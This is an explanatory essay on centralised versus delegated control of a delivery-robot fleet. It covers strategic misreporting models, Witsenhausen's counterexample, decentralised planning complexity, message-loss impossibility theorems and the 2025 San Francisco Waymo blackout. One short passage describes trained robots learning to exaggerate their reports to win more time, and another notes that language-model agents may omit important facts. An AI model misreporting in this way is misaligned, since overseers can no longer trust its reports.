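More ranges would help, but each has to be 4*b* (here 24 minutes) wider than the one below it, so a third doesn't fit into the hour. Even a tiny bias removes a lot of detail. With *b* = 0.01, or 36 seconds, the formulas in *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) allow only seven ranges, and dispatch's typical error is still about 3.4 minutes.

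Now let *b* be 0.3, or 18 minutes. The dividing point would be ½ − 0.6 = −0.1, which is outside the hour, so no truthful pair of reports exists. When *b* is 0.25 or more, dispatch learns nothing from the robots, so it does best to allow 30 minutes every time, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Deciding or delegating

Dispatch could instead let the contractor set the allowance. This is *delegation*, letting a unit decide for itself within limits the centre sets. Without a limit, the contractor always chooses *x* + *b*, so dispatch always loses *b*². As Ottaviani points out, the result is the same if dispatch takes every figure the robots report at face value.

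The table compares the expected losses, with the typical error in brackets.

| Who sets the allowance | b = 0.1 (6 minutes) | b = 0.3 (18 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, after the best available report | 0.031 (10.5 min) | 0.083 (17.3 min) |
| The contractor | 0.010 (6.0 min) | 0.090 (18.0 min) |
| The contractor, up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 (5.6 min) | 0.054 (13.9 min) |

With the small bias, dispatch gets much closer to its preferred outcome by delegating the decision, because every allowance, though six minutes too long, reflects everything the robot knows. With the large bias, dispatch does slightly better by ignoring the robots and deciding for itself. Ottaviani shows that in this model full delegation is better for dispatch than keeping the decision whenever reports carry any information, and remains better until *b* reaches about 0.289. So in the narrow band from 0.25 to 0.289,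 dispatch should let the contractor decide even though the contractor's reports are worthless.

The cap does better than either extreme. For *b* = 0.3, it is 42 minutes. The contractor takes the full 42 minutes whenever a trip needs 24 or more. Those trips need 42 minutes on average, so the cap removes the worst excesses and gives them the right amount of time on average. Ottaviani credits this solution to Bengt Holmström's work of the 1970s. Dispatch has to know the contractor's bias to set the cap.

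Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches the same conclusion more generally. Delegating is better than listening as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the centre's uncertainty. The AI reply to Hayek applies here because better forecasts reduce that uncertainty. If they let dispatch narrow a trip's likely duration to a range less than about 21 minutes wide, a contractor's extra knowledge no longer makes up for a six-minute bias, and dispatch should decide for itself. A capable central AI can therefore weaken the case for delegation even if it gets no honest reports from its units.

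Delegation works only if dispatch leaves the contractor's decision alone. When the contractor chooses 30 minutes, dispatch can work out that the trip needs 24 and will be tempted to cut the allowance. If the contractor expects that, it will choose a longer one, and dispatch will once again be unable to tell exactly how long the trip needs. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the centre worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Full control requires the power to overrule a unit in every situation, but a centre with that power gets vaguer reports unless it can credibly promise not to use it.

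But the gain comes from the promise, so the contractor doesn't need to have the final say. Dispatch could get the same result by keeping the decision and committing to a published rule: "we will allow whatever you ask, up to 42 minutes." Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein note in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* that when the centre can commit to any such rule, delegation is at best as good as central decision-making and often worse. They study organisations whose contracts can cover only a limited number of contingencies, so the centre can't write every rule it would like.

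The kind of decision also matters. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no choices, such as whether a robot may enter a building site. When the centre has no information of its own and the unit's advice is informative, the outcome is the same whether the centre decides after hearing the advice or lets the unit decide.

Units may also choose what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) describe an expert who learns only what serves his own choice when he is given the decision. If he has to persuade someone else, he can have reason to gather information that is useful to both of them, and that person then does better to take his advice than to delegate the decision to him. Similarly, a contractor with full discretion might use its sensors to monitor what wears out its wheels but not what shakes the parcels.

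A greater need for coordination does not always favour central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see coordination as the main attraction of central control, since a hub needs only one link to each unit. But Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model divisions with their own interests and find that as the need to coordinate grows, divisions communicate worse with headquarters and better with each other. Decentralised decisions can therefore work better even when coordination is extremely important.

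### Changing the incentives

All these losses depend on misreporting being unpunished and unchecked. A company can often change that. If six extra minutes are worth 10 pence to the contractor and dispatch inspects one trip in a hundred, a fine of more than £10 for each false report removes the gain. But the inspection has to reveal how much time the trip needed. If an inspector can judge that only to within ten minutes, a six-minute exaggeration is safe. Token penalties don't help much either. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds that as the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches the one with no penalty. It may be simpler for the company to pay for the wheels, so that the contractor no longer wants the extra time.

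Evidence can do more than fines to reveal what the robots know. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which the sender can lie without penalty with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Camera footage is close to the latter if nobody can forge it. Robots on the worst pavements send footage because it gets them the longest allowances. Dispatch then concludes that a robot without footage had an easier trip, and shortens its allowance. That gives the robots on the next-worst pavements a reason to send theirs, and so on down to the easiest trips. This stops working if cameras sometimes fail, because dispatch can't tell whether a robot is withholding footage or has none.

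Failures can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that an unreliable link can carry information that a perfect one cannot. Take *b* = 0.3 again, and suppose the robots send a message only if a trip needs more than 8 minutes, over a link that loses about 13.5 per cent of messages at random. Dispatch allows 34 minutes when it receives a message. When it receives nothing, it can't tell a short trip from a lost message, so it allows 18. For a trip that needs exactly 8 minutes, the contractor wants 26, halfway between 18 and 34, so it has no reason to cheat. On a perfect link, silence would mean a very short trip and dispatch would allow 4 minutes, so the contractor would have its robots send the message for any trip that needs more than 1 minute. Once dispatch adjusted its allowances to that, every robot would send the message. The unreliable link reduces the expected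 loss from 0.083 to 0.070, though nobody would degrade a network for this purpose, and the cap still does better, at 0.054.

Several units can report on the same fact, such as two robots crossing the same square. If they belong to different contractors that both want more time, dispatch could use the lower of their two figures, so that neither gains by exaggerating alone. But if each contractor expects the other to add six minutes, both can get what they want by adding six, without communicating. Sources with opposite interests, such as a contractor that wants slow trips and a shop that wants fast ones, would find it harder to settle on the same false figure. Averaging over many robots cancels their random errors but does not remove a shared bias. Mookherjee (2006) concludes in the survey *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* that collusion among subordinates typically widens the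 range of cases in which delegation does as well as any arrangement could.

The strategic problem disappears if the company builds its own robots and gives them no aims other than its own. Then *b* is zero, exact reports are safe, and in the model there is no reason to delegate. The robots can still report wrongly. If their software always adds six minutes as a safety margin, dispatch can measure the error and subtract it, because the software will not increase the margin in response. Language-model agents that summarise their work for one another can also leave out something important, even when their aims don't conflict.

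Even robots that the company owns can develop the contractor's bias if they learn how to report. Suppose the company trains them with a score that penalises collisions but not lateness, and their reports affect how much time they get. Training would then favour exaggerated reports that win them more time, and each time dispatch corrected for the exaggeration, further training could restore it.

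## Writing the rules in advance

A dispatch centre that cannot react in time, or cannot collect all of its robots' data, can still decide in advance what each robot should do in each situation. It installs these decisions as rules, which the robots apply without waiting for the network.

Researchers call this central planning with local execution. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a *local policy* as a mapping from everything a unit has observed so far to an action. The centre chooses the local policies of all its units together, as one *joint policy*.

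Suppose two robots approach a narrow footbridge from opposite ends and cannot see each other. If both follow the rule "cross when the bridge looks clear", they will sometimes meet in the middle. If dispatch reserves the even minutes for eastbound robots and the odd minutes for westbound ones, they never meet, and neither robot has to send a message.

This is still built-in control, since dispatch wrote the rules. It also makes several of the six conditions easier to meet, because the company can deliver and authenticate the rules once, in the depot, and each robot assesses its own situation on the spot. But a robot's action can depend only on what that robot has observed. No pair of rules can let the robot with the more urgent parcel cross first, since neither robot knows what the other is carrying.

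### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The rules also have to fit one another, which is hard to arrange even for two robots that act once each. Hans Witsenhausen published the standard example in 1968. In a pavement version, two robots have to bring a trolley to a mark. The trolley starts at a random distance *x*₀ from the mark, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 5 metres. The first robot measures *x*₀ exactly and pushes the trolley by *u*₁, to *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. The second robot measures *x*₁ with a sensor that is typically off by 1 metre, and moves the trolley back by *u*₂, which leaves it at *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂. The robots cannot communicate. Only the first robot's pushes cost anything, and dispatch wants rules that minimise

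J = k² E[u₁²] + E[x₂²],

where E stands for the average. In the standard benchmark *k* is 0.2, so a push costs 0.04 times its length squared.

If a single controller remembered all the measurements, the best rule for a problem of this type would be linear, with each push a fixed fraction of the estimated distance. Witsenhausen showed that the best rule need not be linear when the second controller lacks the first one's information.

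Linear rules do badly on the benchmark. If the first robot leaves the trolley alone, *J* is about 0.962, nearly all of it due to the second robot's sensor. The best linear rule only lowers this to 0.960. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that two linear rules tie for best in this case. One amounts to removing about 4 per cent of the distance, and the other about 96 per cent.

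Under Witsenhausen's rule, the first robot pushes the trolley to exactly 5 metres from the mark, on whichever side it already is. The second robot then only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and it can move the trolley exactly onto the mark. Its sensor confuses the two positions less than once in three million trips. Lee, Lau and Ho later found a lower-cost rule with seven levels, at 0 and at about 6.5, 13.2 and 19.9 metres on either side. The first robot's pushes are shorter, and the second robot can still nearly always tell which level the trolley is at. The costs of the two nonlinear rules in the table come from a comparison in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025).

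| First robot's rule | Cost of its pushes | Cost of the final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trolley alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Push to 5 metres, either side | 0.404 | 0.000002 | 0.404 |
| Push to one of seven levels | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

Further refinements have lowered the cost very little. *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) lists a lowest cost of 0.1669, so the best linear rule has nearly six times the cost of the best rule known.

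The first robot's push moves the trolley and also lets the second robot work out where the trolley is, because the second robot knows which positions the first one uses. A company gets the same benefit if its robots leave trolleys only in painted bays. Dispatch therefore has to write the two rules together, because leaving a trolley five metres from the mark makes sense only if the next robot's rule accounts for that position.

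Longer chains make this harder. Zhu and Başar point out that with three or more controllers, each one in the middle has to read its predecessor's signal and send its own through the same control action. In a three-stage example, they found three sets of linear rules that no small adjustment improves, and the best choice among them changes abruptly at two values of the initial uncertainty, so a planner who fine-tunes one set could miss a better one.

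If the first robot could send its measurement, a single number, to the second over a perfect link, the first could leave the trolley alone and the second could move it exactly onto the mark. The cost would be zero, which no rule written in advance can achieve. Real links are imperfect, though, and Grover and Sahai (2010) argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate channel.

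Nobody has found a formula for the best pair of rules, and Lu and Li (2026) offer a reason in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. They prove that at σ = 5, if *k* is below about 1.98, no finite number of straight or polynomial pieces can describe the best first rule exactly. By their formula, linear rules are optimal only at or above that value, which would make the penalty on the first robot's pushes about a hundred times the benchmark's. Telsang and colleagues treat *k* = 1 as a linear case at the same σ, so if Lu and Li are right, nonlinear rules probably have only a tiny advantage there.

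None of this prevents a company from installing a good rule. Lu and Li say their theorem does not imply a performance gap between the exact optimum and simpler approximations. Grover and Sahai show that in two variants of the problem, one with bounded noise and one with an adversary, rules with fixed levels stay within a constant factor of the optimum, while linear rules can be worse by any factor.

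Such guarantees depend on the kind of noise. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) studies a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which positions come in discrete steps. Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and, as the title indicates, approximating it is also hard. The paper notes that such hardness results have no implications for the original problem.

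### Counting the plans

Most robots act more than once, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a robot can go or wait at each of five steps, and between steps its sensor reads either "clear" or "blocked". A complete plan needs one action for the start, one for each of the 2 possible first readings, and one for each of the 4, 8 and 16 longer sequences of readings. That makes 31 choices with two options each, so there are 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2.1 billion. Any plan for one robot can go with any plan for another, so two such robots have 2⁶² joint plans. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about 146 years. With a sixth step there are 2¹²⁶ joint plans, and the same computer would need more than two billion trillion years.

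A good algorithm doesn't have to check every possible plan, so a large number of plans doesn't by itself make planning hard. A centre that receives both robots' readings can combine them into one set of probabilities for the current state of the street and use it to choose the next actions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that separate units generally have no such single estimate to work from. Each robot's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on readings the first robot hasn't seen and on a rule the planner is still choosing.

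If one decision-maker sees the full state, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning is *NEXP-complete* if two or more units have separate observations, even when all the units share the same goal. No polynomial-time algorithm can then solve every case, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size *n*.

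Their proof uses a tiling puzzle as the planning problem. The puzzle has a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares and several types of tile, with restrictions on which types may lie next to each other. Each of two robots receives the coordinates of one square and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. The robots fail if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Since any two squares may come up, the only safe joint policy is for both robots to carry the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Giving out the coordinates takes 40 steps, but the tiling has more than a million squares, and the planner must determine whether a correct one exists.

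Few delivery rounds resemble that puzzle. *Worst-case* hardness means that some problems defeat every fast algorithm, but a fleet's actual problems may be much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that if the units' observations together reveal the full state, and no unit affects what another observes or how it moves, planning becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but less so than the general case. If the units also share a single goal and every action costs the same, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Robots are nearly independent in this way when they work on different streets, but not when they meet at a footbridge.

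The company can also settle for simpler rules. Instead of a plan for every sequence of readings, each robot could have a controller with two memory states. Each state specifies an action and which state to enter after each reading. Without random choices, there are only 64 such controllers, and so 4,096 pairs, however many steps the job takes. A computer can find the best pair, though it may be worse than the best full plan. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* uses similar small controllers but allows random choices.

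### Central training with local execution

In machine learning, the usual way to produce such rules is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The company trains all the robots' controllers together, normally in a simulator. The training program can use every robot's position and camera images to score the group's performance, and it adjusts all the controllers accordingly. Each finished controller takes only its own robot's observations as input, so it can run without a link. Two controllers trained this way might learn the footbridge timetable, or something equally good, without an engineer having thought of it.

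Witsenhausen's problem is a small test of learned rules. Telsang and colleagues report a cost of 0.1735 for an earlier solution that used a neural network with one hidden layer, about 4 per cent above the best cost known. That is a good result for a problem that mathematicians have been unable to solve exactly since 1968, but it involves only two controllers that act once each, so it is little evidence of how learned rules would work for 10,000 robots. It also took decades of rival attempts to establish that 0.1735 is close to the best. A company that trains its own fleet usually has no such comparison, so it can measure how well its rules perform but not how much better they could be.

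### When a unit loses information its rule relies on

Rules can also fail when a unit stops receiving information that the designer assumed it would have. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) distinguish an offline phase, when the designer gives the units their rules, from an online phase, when the designer can no longer help.

In the model, each robot has a score for every combination of actions. From time to time, one robot checks what the others are doing and switches to the action that gives it the highest score. The designer sets the scores so that when a switch raises a robot's score, it raises the value of the fleet's result by the same amount. Game theorists call this a *potential game*. As long as every robot has full information, every switch that changes a robot's score improves the fleet's result.

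Now robot 1 loses contact with robot 2. The two are only weakly coupled, in that nothing robot 2 does can change robot 1's score by more than a small amount ε. Suppose the fleet's best possible result is worth £10 and ε is 1p. Robot 1 still knows what it would score in each case, in pence:

| Robot 1's action | If robot 2 is on the north side | If robot 2 is on the south side |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
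| Go | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Robot 2 is in fact on the north side, so robot 1 should go. But waiting has a better best case, worst case and average than going, so robot 1 waits whichever of these it compares, and the mistake costs the fleet a tenth of a penny.

One such mistake hardly matters, but the other robots react to it. Robot 3 sees robot 1 waiting and makes a switch that is right in the new circumstances. That can give robot 1 a similar choice, which it also gets wrong, and the fleet's result can keep getting worse over many such rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, there is a potential game in which this process makes the best result the fleet can settle into after the failure worth at most ε times the worst it could have settled into before. In this example, ε is a thousandth. The result holds for every reasonable way of filling in the missing information, even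 if robot 1 picks its method after seeing the game. Letting the robots occasionally try other actions at random does not prevent the loss either.

The staircase has to be long, however. If robot 1's estimate for each action lies between the best and worst cases, a wrong switch costs the fleet at most 2ε, or 2p. The other robots' switches never lower the total, so losing the whole £10 takes at least 500 mistakes. Small systems don't have room for that. Brown and colleagues show that robots which mostly choose the best-scoring action, but sometimes experiment, keep in the long run at least a share

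1 − 8εN

of the best result, where ε is measured as a fraction of that result and *N* is the number of possible combinations of actions. Three robots with two actions each have 8 combinations, so they keep at least 93.6 per cent. Ten such robots have 1,024 combinations, and the formula guarantees nothing.

The harm also disappears if ε is exactly zero. Otherwise, giving all the robots the same score helps only partly. When robot 1 assumes that robot 2 is doing whatever suits them best, the fleet can still settle on the best overall result, but random experiments can also move it to a bad one. Oddly, the fleet does better if every other robot also loses contact with robot 2 and makes the same assumption. It then keeps at least 1 − ε of the best result, or £9.99, because no robot is reacting to information that robot 1 lacks. Brown and colleagues warn against taking this as design advice.

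The paper's bad cases were built for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how often such cases would occur in a real fleet. The robots in the model also have no memory. A robot that remembered its past scores might notice that they kept falling, but the paper leaves open how much that would help. Until that is known, a designer of a large fleet should test what happens when a link fails, even one that seems unimportant.

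### Situations nobody foresaw

A designer can anticipate a lost link, but may not anticipate every other problem. Suppose a builder has just laid a strip of wet concrete, and nobody at the company ever considered that possibility. The concrete looks like clean, empty pavement to the robot's camera, so the robot follows its rule, drives on, and sinks in.

Software of this kind always produces some action, so in that sense the robot had a rule for this situation. But the planner had chosen that action for clear pavement. In the model used by Bernstein and colleagues, planning starts from a table of possible states and their probabilities, and the best joint policy is the one that performs best under that table. If the table did not include concrete, a better planning algorithm would not have kept the robot out of it.

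Instructing a robot to stop and ask for help when unsure is sensible, but it works only if the robot can tell that something is unusual. Here it can't, because the picture matches thousands of harmless ones. All 10,000 robots carry the same rule, so each one that comes down the street will make the same mistake, whereas human couriers might act differently from one another.

Still, a rule can cover events its writer didn't foresee. "Back up if the wheels meet unexpected resistance" would get the robot out of shallow concrete, and also out of sand, snow and mud. In the same way, JPL's planners could prepare for rocks they had not seen on any map. General rules like this don't cover events unlike anything the writer had in mind, and only experience on real pavements can show how common those are.

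The company can learn from that experience if it can change the rules. Brown and colleagues assume that the designer is absent once the units start work, but a dispatch centre usually operates all day. When the first robot gets stuck, dispatch can look at the pictures, close the street to the rest of the fleet and send out a better rule that night. This requires a working link and robots that recognise the new rule as genuine, but these conditions have to hold much less often than if dispatch gave every order live.

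Sometimes the unforeseen event happens at the centre. A customer cancels at noon, or the company decides it no longer wants its robots near a school. A robot's sensors cannot detect either event, so neither can trigger a rule installed that morning, and dispatch has to send an order.

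## When messages are lost or the link fails

An order from dispatch crosses a mobile network, which sometimes loses messages. Dispatch can ask the robot to confirm that the order arrived, but the network may lose the confirmation too. Several theorems show that some kinds of certainty are impossible under these conditions. Most orders don't need that much certainty, but what a robot does when it stops receiving orders can matter a great deal, as two recent robotaxi failures show.

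### Two generals

Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger they send. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described the problem in 1975, with gangsters instead of generals, and Jim Gray gave it its usual name in 1978.

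A delivery company could face the same problem at a tram crossing. Suppose dispatch can hold the trams while robot 4,117 crosses the rails. If the robot crosses without a hold, a tram may hit it. If dispatch holds the trams and the robot doesn't cross, several hundred passengers wait needlessly. So the company wants either both the hold and the crossing to happen, or neither.

Dispatch sends "cross at 14:05" and waits for a confirmation before it holds the trams. The robot confirms but can't tell whether its confirmation arrived, so it waits for dispatch to acknowledge it. Dispatch sends the acknowledgment but can't tell whether that arrived either.

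No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a fixed procedure, without random choices, ensures that the two sides always do the same thing, whatever messages the link loses, and that they sometimes go ahead. Among the cases where both go ahead, consider one in which the fewest messages arrive. If that minimum is above zero, suppose the link had instead lost the last message to arrive and everything sent after it. The sender of that message would have received exactly what it received before, so it would still go ahead. The other side would have to go ahead too, because the two always do the same thing. Both would then go ahead with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the minimum. The minimum must therefore be zero, which means both sides go ahead even when no messages arrive.

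The theorem matters only when both kinds of mismatch are unacceptable. At the tram crossing, one is much worse than the other, so dispatch can hold the trams first and then send "cross before 14:06 or not at all". It releases the trams at 14:07, which leaves a minute for differences between the clocks. Whichever messages are lost, the robot won't meet a tram unless it breaks down on the rails. If the order is lost, the passengers wait unnecessarily.

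Many orders don't require joint action. If dispatch orders a robot back to the depot and receives a confirmation, dispatch can be certain that the order arrived. The robot can't tell whether its confirmation got through, but it can return anyway.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain what the generals lack. They count a unit as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the unit has observed and received. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With E for "everyone knows" and C for "it is common knowledge that",

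C p = E p and E E p and E E E p and so on.

When dispatch's order arrives, the robot knows the plan. When the robot's confirmation arrives, dispatch knows that the robot knows it. Each further message adds one more level of knowledge about what the other knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so a finite exchange can't produce it. Halpern and Moses prove that units need common knowledge to be sure of acting at the same moment, and that they cannot gain common knowledge of anything new over a link that may lose messages.

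The same is true of a link that loses nothing, if delivery times are slightly uncertain and the units don't share a perfect clock. Strictly speaking, dispatch can therefore never make 10,000 robots switch to new rules at exactly the same instant, but the company hardly needs such precision. If every message arrives within two seconds and the robots' clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds, dispatch can announce ten seconds ahead that the new rules start at 14:05, and all the robots will switch within 10 milliseconds of one another. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for such cases. A time margin doesn't help with lost messages, though, because the generals' proof doesn't depend on timing.

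Units can also start out with common knowledge. The footbridge timetable of even and odd minutes works because dispatch installs it in every robot in the depot.

### Silent or slow

Dispatch also has to decide how long to wait for a confirmation. The same difficulty arises inside the centre, which probably runs on several servers so that the fleet can keep working if one server fails. If two robots request the footbridge at once, the servers have to agree on which robot gets it, which computer scientists call reaching *consensus*.

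Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee that servers will reach agreement when there is no upper limit on how long a message or a server may take, there are no clocks to measure the delay, and the servers make no random choices. The result holds even though they assumed that every message eventually arrives unaltered, no server sends false information, and at most one server crashes.

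Under those conditions, nobody can tell a crashed server from a slow one. The other servers could wait for it forever, but if they carry on without it, it may still be working and have chosen the other robot. The proof shows that every procedure has a starting point from which either outcome is possible, and that an unlucky enough series of delays can keep both possible indefinitely.

The theorem still allows a procedure that never gives contradictory answers, but such a procedure may fail to give an answer at all. In practice, designers relax one of the assumptions. Ben-Or showed in 1983 that servers which make random choices can reach agreement with probability 1, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that servers can also reach agreement if delays eventually stay within some limit. Many real systems require a majority for every decision. With five servers, any two majorities share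 at least one server, so two conflicting decisions can't both get a majority. The system still works if two servers crash, because the other three are a majority.

Dispatch faces the same uncertainty about a robot that has stopped reporting, which may be in a tunnel or may have fallen into a canal. It can set a time limit, after which it sends another robot for the parcel, but it still won't know what happened to the first one. With a short limit, dispatch will sometimes send a second robot unnecessarily. A longer limit makes this less likely but delays recovery of the parcel when the first robot has failed.

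### When the network splits

Sometimes a fault cuts a network into two parts that both keep working, which is called a partition. During a partition, a system must give up either consistency (every answer reflects the latest completed change) or availability (every request to a working server eventually gets an answer). Eric Brewer proposed this in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002. It is called the *CAP theorem*, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

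The proof is essentially the following example. Suppose dispatch has one server north of the river and one south of it, and the cable between them breaks. An engineer closes the footbridge on the northern server. A robot then asks the southern server whether the bridge is open. If the server answers from its own records, it will wrongly tell the robot that the bridge is open. If it waits to check with the northern server, the robot gets no answer until the cable is repaired.

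The theorem forces this choice only while the network is split, and a company can choose differently for different information. An old traffic map is better than none, so the southern server should send it. But that server should refuse to give out footbridge reservations that the northern server may also be giving out. If five servers split into three and two, the group of three can keep making decisions by majority, and the other two have to refuse requests that need a decision.

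A robot without a signal has much the same choice as the southern server. It can wait, or it can act on its stored orders, which dispatch may have since changed.

### Sending the order again

None of these theorems gives the probability of failure, which a company can often make very small. Suppose each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. If dispatch sends an order three times, the chance that a particular robot misses all three is 0.1³, or 0.001.

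| Sends per robot | Chance that one robot misses the order | Robots that miss it, on average | Chance that all 10,000 receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If dispatch sends an order three times, any one robot is almost certain to receive it, but there is almost no chance that all 10,000 will. If the order is to avoid a collapsed bridge, the ten or so robots that miss it could still try to cross. Four more sends make delivery to the whole fleet as likely as delivery to a single robot was after three.

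Confirmations let dispatch send fewer orders, because it can resend only to the robots that haven't confirmed. If the link also loses one confirmation in ten, the order and its confirmation both get through 81 per cent of the time, and dispatch needs about 12,300 orders in all, compared with 70,000 for seven sends each. After three rounds, about 69 robots will still not have confirmed. About ten of them will have missed the order and the other 59 will have received it, but dispatch can't tell which are which.

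Resending orders can also cause errors. A robot that receives "move forward two metres" three times may move six metres. Engineers avoid this by numbering the orders, so that the robot ignores repeats, or by specifying a position instead of a movement.

The calculation also depends heavily on the losses being independent. A robot in a tunnel will miss all seven messages if they are sent within a second. If 1 per cent of the fleet has no signal, 100 robots will miss the order however often dispatch repeats it in that time. Dispatch would do better to try again ten minutes later.

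### Three fallback rules

Until then, each of those robots needs a *fallback rule* for what to do when orders stop arriving. A common way to detect a failure is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the centre sends at regular intervals. Suppose dispatch sends one every second, the link loses one in ten, and a robot applies its fallback rule after three missing heartbeats in a row. Across the fleet, there would be about nine false alarms a second. If the robots wait for seven missing heartbeats, there are only about three false alarms an hour, but a robot with a broken link then travels about 10 metres before it reacts.

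The simplest fallback rule is to stop. It requires little more than brakes, is easy to test, and keeps the unit from acting on outdated orders. It suits a parked Mars rover or a robot at the edge of a wide pavement, but not a drone in the air or a robot halfway across a tram line.

A unit can instead keep following its last order. This works well if the order stays right for longer than the outage lasts, as a route usually does during ten seconds in a tunnel, but badly if the event that breaks the link also changes the street. A flood, for instance, can knock out a phone mast and cover the pavement that the robot is about to use.

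The unit can also decide locally, using its own sensors and built-in rules. This can handle the flood only if the unit judges such situations well enough. Two robots that have both lost contact may make conflicting choices, such as entering the footbridge from opposite ends.

Designers can combine the rules. A robot might continue for a few seconds, then look for a safe place out of the way and stop there.

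### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

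But a Waymo car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that its choice is safe. During the blackout, these requests built up into a backlog, and cars stood in the road waiting for an answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing held the following March, reports that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for at least two minutes. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since The Voice of San Francisco mentions almost 1,600 stoppages and Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at only 800 to 1,000 cars.

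A Waymo representative told state regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least three. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

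The figure of 7,000 suggests that the cars could usually cope with a dark junction, but Waymo doesn't say how many crossings they made without help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, so some messages may have been lost. Waymo blames the backlog, though, and a late answer holds up a car at a junction just as a lost one does. At least part of the link must have worked, because Waymo was later able to direct the fleet to pull over and park.

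In some places, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. A central system that could see the whole street could choose the order, so this part of the problem needed more central coordination.

### A queue for help

A small increase in requests can cause a backlog. According to KQED, Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can clear 140 requests a minute.

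If 100 requests arrive each minute, the operators are free nearly a third of the time. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue waits more than four minutes for an answer. When the rate falls back to 100, the operators need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

A real queue would not keep growing like that, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If the 200 requests a minute come from 900 cars that each send one every four and a half minutes while driving, the queue levels off with 630 cars moving and 270 standing. Of the standing cars, 70 are being served, and each stop lasts about two minutes. The overload therefore leaves nearly a third of the fleet standing in the road at any moment, and the real number could be higher if standing cars block moving ones.

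To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company would need 100 operators or would have to cut the time per request to 21 seconds. It could also reduce the number of requests. They were all about the same blackout, so one message that a district had no power could answer many of them. In Ashby's terms, thousands of dark signals can count as one disturbance if the same response suits them all.

A staff that is large enough on an ordinary day may therefore be too small in an emergency. The 70 operators could serve a much larger fleet if its cars had problems at different times, but in a blackout many cars have the same problem within minutes.

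### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

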